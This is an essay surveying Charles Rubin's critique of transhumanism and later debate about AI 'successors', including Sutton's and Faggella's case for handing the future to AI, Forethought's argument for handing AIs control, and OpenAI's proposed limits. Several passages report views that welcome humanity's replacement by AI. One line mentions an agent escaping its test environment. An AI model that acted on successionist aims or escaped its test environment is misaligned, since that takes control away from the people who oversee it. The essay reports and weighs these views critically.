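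The strength of Rubin's argument depends on how much changes. He compares the machine and its human original to an adult and the baby in an old photograph, whom the adult can't remember being. But parents still think a happy adulthood is good for their baby. If a copy kept someone's memories and affections for a century, we could judge its life reasonably well. The Claremont reviewer adds that truth, beauty and virtue would remain good for any successor, and asks what other goods there could be. Rubin's argument is much stronger against Moravec's distant future, where by Moravec's account the memories and interests are gone.

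Extinctionists sometimes answer that evolution demands our replacement whatever we think of it. Rubin replies:

1. Evolution may one day favour machines over humans, but nothing in evolutionary theory obliges a species to "commit suicide".
2. Humans might win the contest or postpone losing it, and giving up early helps only the other side.
3. So even a correct prediction that machines will win gives us no reason to help them.

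Rubin borrows from Butler's *Erewhon* the practical lesson that people may have to act before the machines show their full powers. He also thinks a defeated competitor is more likely to be "prey" than "parent". This reply works against anyone who treats evolution as an authority, but not against someone who wants machines to take over because the machines' lives would be better than ours.

In 2008 Rubin had argued that a change counts as progress only if it leads towards some goal. The book, in the passage that The New Atlantis reprints, explains why he thinks transhumanists have none, and charges them with nihilism:

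1. Transhumanists accept the Darwinian view that nature has no goals, and they reject religion as a source of values.
2. They are left with values that people construct as their powers grow, and nobody can foresee what posthuman powers would do to those values.
3. So they have no standard by which to call the posthuman future progress.

Rubin calls the result "a nihilistic response to the nihilism of the Malthusians and Darwinians". The reader who said that transhumanists treat evolution as a "mother-goddess" was objecting to this passage. He thought transhumanists were dissatisfied with values that people construct and looked to nature for commands ("Evolve! Grow! Get smarter!") in a desperate attempt to escape nihilism. His own view was that the universe is a moral void in which people have to create meaning together.

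Rubin answered that he was less sure about the void. He suggested that transhumanists could accept the reader's view and declare that humanity's chosen purpose is to evolve in many directions, expecting that "the best of these experiments will triumph".

That answer leaves the objection largely intact. Rubin himself described an "evolutionary faith" in 2003, so he can hardly deny that some transhumanists take their purpose from evolution. But the objection doesn't defend their position, because his reply about evolution applies to anyone who does this. The purpose he suggests for them doesn't help much either if winning is the test of which experiment is best, since that is the "might makes right" he found in Haldane. Transhumanists would do better to name some good that doesn't depend on evolution or on winning, as the people who now argue for AI successors have tried to do.

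### People who welcome AI successors

Rubin's argument never depended on machine intelligence being impossible, so advances in AI since 2003 don't refute it, but they have given him new opponents.

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on machines that learn by trial and error. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. His argument has four steps: nobody runs the world on humanity's behalf, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will eventually gain resources and power. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports the same four steps from a speech he gave that month.

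None of this makes succession good, and Sutton accepts that it could go badly, but he has separate reasons for welcoming it. From "the point of view of the universe", he says, history has gone from dust to stars, then to planets with life, and now to designed beings. He thinks we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He had said much the same at a Toronto conference in 2023, where he wanted people to treat some AIs more like citizens than tools, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

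This is close to the evolutionary faith Rubin described, and it has the same gap. Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do with children, and Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone accepts. If there aren't, it is hard to see what would make the new stage of the universe a great one. Patel also pointed out that kinship is not enough reason to hand over the future, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand it to them. Sutton offered one standard, that change should be voluntary. But if power goes to the most intelligent regardless of what anyone wants, most people will have no choice.

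Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, has a fuller answer to Rubin. He wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him as defining this as a successor with more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and, as a result, moral value "than all of humanity". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a symposium he held on the idea in New York in September 2025. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity may not be its best carrier. He saw no reason to tie our moral hopes forever "to 23 chromosomes".

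Faggella doesn't promise that "we" will gain anything, so Rubin's argument about who enjoys the goods doesn't apply to him. He also names a standard that doesn't depend on evolution, the amount and quality of conscious experience. Rubin could still object that nobody can compare what we would lose with the kinds of value that Faggella says humans could never imagine. Vox's reporter objects that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us".

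Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the same reporter that it would be fine if no humans survived. Moravec had promised to preserve the person, but this researcher said only that the human spirit would in a sense live on, because AIs learn from human writing.

Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, presents the astronomer Martin Rees as believing that humanity is a stepping stone to designed minds. But the title Faggella chose for an interview with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes AI that develops our values "Without Replacing Them".

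In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026) argues that the label "successionist" obscures a larger group. Many people in Silicon Valley, Torres writes, reject rule by alien machines but want posthumans who are transformed versions of themselves. By Rubin's definition that is also extinction, for the same reason that choosing to become a machine is.

It isn't always clear whether someone who welcomes superintelligence also welcomes humanity's replacement. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", meaning humanity. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to be endorsing replacement. The post doesn't mention what happens to people afterwards.

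### People who fear it, risk it or expect it

OpenAI's leaders reject the successionists' goal. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

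OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Critics may think this reckless, especially since OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment. But risking replacement is different from wanting it, so Rubin's word "extinctionist" doesn't apply. The statement's limits would interest him, though, because they are relative to human abilities and can loosen as those abilities grow, so people who enhanced themselves could allow more powerful machines.

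Some people who work on AI expect humans to lose control but don't welcome it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who, like Sutton, expects a superintelligence to rule us, but who takes no pride in the prospect. He hopes it will rule kindly. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he was more afraid that everyone would die.

Others would deliberately hand control to AIs while keeping humanity alive. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls this view "handoverism". Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has denied holding it, but Williams doubts him because of his earlier writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders. Forethought, a research group, has published an argument for such a handoff. It is based on the expectation that AIs will make much better decisions than we do on many important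 subjects, and that an AI that locked in today's values would miss nearly everything worth having. The same piece discusses the worry that AIs might discover moral truths so strange that acting on them would look bad by our present values. Rubin raised that worry in 2003, when he wrote that we might be unable to tell advanced benevolence from malevolence.

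## Is Rubin's history accurate, and does it count against transhumanism?

Nathaniel Comfort's remark about plot summary, which Rubin answered by counting pages, was a small part of his case against the book. In Issues in Science and Technology, he also accused Rubin of "cherry-picking a handful of novels and creative nonfiction publications". He complained that Rubin never argues that these works are typical or important, and even admits that some are minor. He was puzzled that Rubin included people who listen for alien signals, since they have no plans to alter humanity and their assumption of mediocrity is a form of the modesty that Rubin recommends. It also puzzled him that Rubin didn't explain why he chose nanotechnology over genomics or neuroscience.

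Comfort's review is not a reliable guide to what Rubin wrote. Rubin replied in The New Atlantis that Comfort could not tell a summary from an analysis and had missed the thesis about Malthus and Darwin. The review mentions neither man. The book's editor added in a comment that Comfort describes a discussion of the Progressive era that isn't in the book and overlooks its discussion of diversity.

But Rubin doesn't explain in his reply how he chose his authors. If he picked people because they imagined humanity's replacement, their agreement can't show that Malthus and Darwin led them to the idea. He would also need to look at people who took both men seriously and never wanted humanity replaced. Mark Blitz admired the book, but in the Claremont Review of Books he wished for a more systematic examination.

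Comfort also points out that the book discusses no women. Rubin dismissed this criticism as dogma, but the omission bears on his thesis. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) mentions the feminist Shulamith Firestone, who argued that women would be fully free only when technology spared them from carrying children. She wanted something like Haldane's ectogenesis, for a reason that neither Malthus nor Darwin explains.

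### Influence or resemblance

Rubin's publisher says that he "traces the intellectual origins" of the movement to replace humanity. A claim about origins needs evidence that the later writer knew the earlier one's work, at least at second hand, because two writers can arrive at similar ideas independently.

The evidence is good for the British writers. Coenen (2014), in *Transhumanism and its Genesis*, reports that Reade influenced Wells, and that Bernal was a friend of Haldane and built on *Daedalus*. Bernal's essay came out in the same popular book series as *Daedalus*. Bostrom adds that *Daedalus* was a bestseller and "set off a chain reaction" of writing about the future, including work by Bernal and Stapledon.

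The line of influence is harder to trace after the Second World War. Part of it appears in a 2001 conversation on the mailing list of the Extropians, the group that started modern transhumanism around 1990. In *JD Bernal*, Davis (2001) told the list that he had "stumbled upon" Bernal while reading about Dyson spheres, vast structures that would capture a star's light. He had learned that Freeman Dyson got the idea from Stapledon, who got his from Bernal. Davis found Bernal's essay "very extropian" and guessed that everyone else already knew it.

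Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: JD Bernal*, quoted a 1963 passage in which Arthur C. Clarke named Bernal as probably the first person to suggest that people might combine with machines. Sandberg (2001), in another *Re: JD Bernal*, called Bernal "a bit of a high point" of transhumanism before the war.

So Bernal's ideas did reach some later futurists, but Davis was already in the movement when he found them. Max More, who led the Extropians, says he coined the modern sense of "transhumanism" independently, according to Critical Posthumanism, an online encyclopedia. But More did claim Bacon as a much older ancestor. He proposed a calendar with its year zero at the publication of Bacon's *Novum Organum*, so Rubin is not alone in starting with Bacon.

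The evidence that earlier writers influenced Moravec and Kurzweil is mostly that their ideas are similar. Coenen remarks that both Bernal and Kurzweil imagine a universe full of intelligence from Earth, but he doesn't show that Kurzweil took the idea from Bernal.

Rubin's argument may not depend on transhumanists having read Bernal. James Hughes, author of *Citizen Cyborg*, told a transhumanist meeting at Harvard that transhumanists seldom realise how many of their debates repeat those of the Enlightenment. The reporter for The New Atlantis (2010) largely agreed. If people who have never read Bernal keep reaching his conclusions, the premises may lead there, as Rubin thinks.

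Another possible explanation is that readers picked up the idea of machine heirs from magazines, without any crisis over the meaning of progress. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of ideas about machines that reproduce, traces those ideas from Samuel Butler, through the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", to American pulp magazines. In John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932), published 56 years before Moravec's *Mind Children*, two of the last humans console themselves with the thought that "the children of men still live" in their machines.

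### Other places to begin

Other writers start the history of transhumanism at different points. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, an essay series for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Hughes places transhumanism among the Enlightenment philosophies.

| History | Begins with | Transhumanism appears as |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | The *Epic of Gilgamesh*, about 1700 BC | The latest form of an ancient wish to escape human limits |
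| IEET (Hughes) | Enlightenment thinkers of 300 years ago | An heir to the Enlightenment and its unsettled quarrels |
| Rubin | Bacon and Descartes, then Condorcet | A humane hope that turned against humanity |
| Coenen | Reade's book of 1872 | A substitute for empire and religion |

Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, starts from the idea that people have always looked for ways to avoid death. This suits his cause, because if it is true, transhumanists are behaving normally and their critics must justify their objections. Rubin starts with Bacon's hope of relieving human suffering, which makes the wish to avoid death look like a mistaken departure from that hope.

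Coenen's history is more political. Reade travelled through Africa in the age of empire and imagined a human empire over nature that would outlast all the others. Bernal and Haldane were communists who used their visions against the churches and the old ruling class. Coenen finds it odd that leading figures in the computer industry, themselves an establishment, now favour these ideas.

In *Virtual Immortality* (2021), the religious scholar Oliver Krüger connects transhumanist ideas with both Christian hopes about the end of the world and Enlightenment progress, but he does not call transhumanism a religion. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres see the history as one about power. They put transhumanism at the root of a group of philosophies, including longtermism, that they say now drive the effort to build artificial general intelligence.

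Rubin doubted Hughes's version. In The New Atlantis he granted that transhumanists owe their faith in science to the Enlightenment, but suggested that the real power behind them might be Nietzsche, who called man a rope over an abyss leading to the Superman. Hughes answered there that most transhumanists have no passion to become supermen. Bostrom thinks the likeness to Nietzsche is superficial, because Nietzsche wanted exceptional individuals to grow in spirit and had no interest in technology. Rubin admitted that few transhumanists, if any, had fully faced what they share with Nietzsche, so he was relying on resemblance. By 2014 he had given the main role in his account to Malthus and Darwin.

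Coenen provides some independent evidence for half of that thesis. In a 1902 lecture, Wells criticised the philosopher Auguste Comte for imagining nothing higher than man. Wells forgave Comte, who wrote before *On the Origin of Species*, but said that people born since then had "no excuse for any such limited vision". So at least one important figure learned from Darwin that humanity was only a stage. But the thought exhilarated Wells, who still found a "purpose" in the struggle of life, whereas Rubin describes people trying to preserve the idea of progress when nature has no goals. The passages Coenen quotes don't mention Malthus.

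### What an idea's origin can prove

Even if Rubin could show that Kurzweil took everything from Bernal, Kurzweil might still be right. Alchemists looking for the Elixir of Life discovered useful dyes, as Bostrom notes, and that origin did not make the dyes less useful.

A history can still serve as a warning about a way of reasoning that has gone wrong before. Comfort gives the example of 1910, when Mendel's laws seemed to explain heredity completely and people used them to justify segregation, marriage restrictions and sterilisation. Today's enthusiasts for genetic enhancement usually reply that this time parents would choose, not governments. Sandberg made a similar distinction between himself and Bernal, writing that the older transhumanists wanted to direct the evolution of the whole species, while the newer ones want to let people create their own destinies.

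Rubin (2008) argues in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* that free choice doesn't make that much difference, because free choices can add up to the same result. If it did, the history would count much less against transhumanism. Transhumanists expect a continuum, with some people enhanced a great deal and others a little or not at all. Rubin compares this to television. Few Americans had the biggest screen and the most channels, but nearly all had some kind of set, and only a tiny minority refused on principle. People who refused enhancement could become a similar minority.

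His second argument is about parents. The *Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom wrote with help from many others, says the law should stop parents from modifying a child in ways that drastically reduce its options in life. But if enhancement greatly widens those options, leaving a child unenhanced will start to look like reducing them. The state can already treat parents' refusal of a necessary blood transfusion as neglect.

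Both arguments assume that enhancement will be as useful as transhumanists expect, which is fair in an argument against transhumanists. They make it plausible that almost everyone could end up enhanced even if enhancement is voluntary. They don't show that this would be a loss, and two of Rubin's reviewers doubted that it would be.

### Would anything be lost?

Palmer, who wanted to replace "extinction" with "evolution", thought that people who settled other planets would divide the species without ending it. He also thought medical nanotechnology would continue what surgeons already do with metal plates and titanium screws. He is right about these cases, but they are the mild ones. Calling a change "evolution" doesn't rule out extinction, because a species can disappear by evolving into something else. Blitz illustrates the extreme case well by imagining that someone persuades birds to become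 airplanes. The airplanes might fly faster, but he asks what would remain of the birds.

Blitz was much less worried than this suggests. He thought truth, beauty and virtue would stay good, and that our successors would treat us much as each generation treats the one before, with respect and some irritation. Honesty would still differ from lying. There would still be only so many houses on beautiful beaches, so people would still need politics to decide who gets what.

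Rubin best answers this in his 2008 chapter, where he replies to a similar claim in the *FAQ*. Bostrom writes there that what matters is being humane, which includes compassion, humour, curiosity and the wish to be a better person, and that a posthuman could have all of these qualities. Rubin objects that they are good because of the kind of beings we are. Compassion matters to creatures who have separate bodies and can suffer. We admire the wish to be better because improvement is hard and "we can't just buy upgrades". Hughes had imagined people switching between moral outlooks as if they were programs, and Rubin wonders why anyone would choose the benevolent one.

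This argument works better for virtue than for truth. A mathematical proof is as valid for a machine as for a person, and a machine may understand it better. Blitz himself concedes part of Rubin's point when he says that some results, such as victory, are not worth having without effort. If so, a technology that makes effort unnecessary could destroy some goods while seeming to provide them.

Rubin also gives reasons to doubt that our successors would respect us. The *FAQ* argues that the tallest 90 percent of people could band together and kill or enslave the shortest tenth, but don't, so a society can hold together despite such differences. Rubin finds the comparison bizarre, and points to how people have treated animals and what has happened when societies with very different technology met. Besides, doctors already give some short children growth hormone. Rubin's examples don't prove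 that posthumans would be cruel, but they are more relevant than differences in height.

### Bruegel's ploughman and the case for modesty

Rubin finds his alternative in Bruegel's painting, where the ploughman keeps working while Icarus drowns. "Even four millennia before Bruegel there was food to grow," he writes in a passage quoted by Blitz, and there were disobedient children and goods to trade. Because ordinary life has stayed so recognisable, people can compare their lives with their ancestors' and judge which changes were improvements.

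As Law & Liberty explains, Rubin would have us judge each invention by what it does to ordinary lives and to the relationships that give them meaning. He thinks we should see how one change turns out before making the next, because we can't foresee every consequence and some people will misuse whatever we invent. He wants us to project "the past and present into the future rather than the other way around".

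But people were glad to lose much of what ordinary life once contained. Tractors have replaced Bruegel's plough in most rich countries, and Rubin, who praises the success of modern science, doesn't call for its return. He therefore needs a way to tell the continuities worth keeping from those that are merely old. His emphasis on relationships helps, but it won't settle many cases. A memory implant, for example, might save a marriage by restoring a failing memory, or ruin it by making forgetting impossible.

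Comfort made a similar point. He asked, "Scale back to where?" and wondered whether Rubin wanted a federal modesty commission. Rubin replied that one could mock the humility Comfort preferred in the same way.

Rubin gives a better reply in his 2008 chapter, which includes examples of restraint. In 2005 Kurzweil joined Bill Joy, a prominent critic of new technologies, in opposing publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have partly failed, yet hardly anyone concludes that bomb plans should be on the web. So people can set particular limits without a general theory of where all limits belong. But these are easy cases, since almost everyone fears a plague or a bomb, and Rubin has the harder task of justifying restraint over things that people want for themselves.

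Comfort argued for humility on the grounds that we know too little to direct our own evolution. Each advance in biology has revealed complexity that nobody suspected, and we would need a nearly complete account of genes, development and ecology. Without one, we "would almost surely muck it up". Rubin replied that people can overestimate their powers and still be gaining power, and that somebody has to decide how to use it.

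The two arguments are more compatible than either man allowed. Comfort has the stronger case against acting soon, and it doesn't depend on agreement about what makes a good life. But his case weakens as knowledge grows, and it has little force against someone who could redesign people safely. Rubin's argument still applies then, because he objects to the goal. He also relies on humility more than he admits, since part of his modesty is the claim that we can't foresee what enhancement will do.

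Some transhumanists would accept that claim. Hughes (2010) wrote in *Problems of Transhumanism* that the scientific worldview supports only uncertainty about the future, and that people may regress or annihilate themselves.

Law & Liberty's reviewer raised a different doubt, about whether modesty could ever win people away from a grand vision. Even the defeat of Marxism, which Rubin uses as a comparison, "remains an incompletely accomplished task", as he puts it. Western countries leave each person to find a meaning in life, so they have no rival vision to offer. The reviewer admired Rubin's account of ordinary life but expected to have to keep making such arguments for ever.

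Jerry Salyer, who recommended the book in Catholic World Report, thinks the problem goes deeper. He sees transhumanists as people honest enough to follow mainstream American ideas to their conclusion. He argues that politicians of both parties already praise "creative destruction" and the freedom to remake oneself, and that large corporations and constant moving have broken up much of the small-town life he values. If he is right, Rubin is asking many people to defend a continuity they have already lost.

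### Rubin's later position

In 2023 Rubin reviewed *The Revolt Against Humanity*, in which the poet and critic Adam Kirsch discusses transhumanists together with radical environmentalists who would welcome a world without people. Rubin had already compared the two groups in *The Green Crusade* (1994), where he discussed the transhumanists' robots alongside Sasquatch, whom one environmentalist had imagined as "a more mature kind of human".

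Kirsch finds both visions disturbing, but he concludes that they have a moral seriousness that ordinary life lacks, because their followers are willing to sacrifice themselves to something greater. He hopes only that he and his readers won't belong to the last generation. In *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, published in The New Atlantis, Rubin calls this irresponsible in the sense of the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people have a duty to work to keep humanity in existence. Rubin also doubts that transhumanists are selfless, since Kurzweil promises his readers immortality and new kinds of sexual pleasure.

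Kirsch had suggested that extinctionists are simply more honest than most people that our species will end. Rubin answers that everyone dies, and nobody thinks this justifies murder or suicide. He adds that a person's death can have meaning because that person connects one generation to the next, and extinction would leave no next generation.

He then borrows an argument from Kant. Progress requires people to work for ends they won't live to enjoy, which would be tragic if their descendants didn't benefit. If there will be no descendants, it is hard to say why anyone should repair a bridge, maintain an institution or have a child. Rubin doesn't blame extinctionists for the neglect he sees around him, but he thinks their ideas will make it worse.

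This position is more demanding than the book's. In 2014 Rubin mainly asked people to expect less and go carefully. By 2023 he was giving them the task of sparing their descendants from extinction "generation by generation by generation". That partly answers Law & Liberty's reviewer, since it offers people a part in something larger than themselves.

The argument from Kant is strong against environmentalists who want no descendants at all, but weaker against Moravec, who would say that the machines are our descendants and will benefit from our work. Rubin replies that superintelligences would be incomprehensible to us. But a medieval mason was building his cathedral for the people who visit it today, even though he could not have comprehended their lives.
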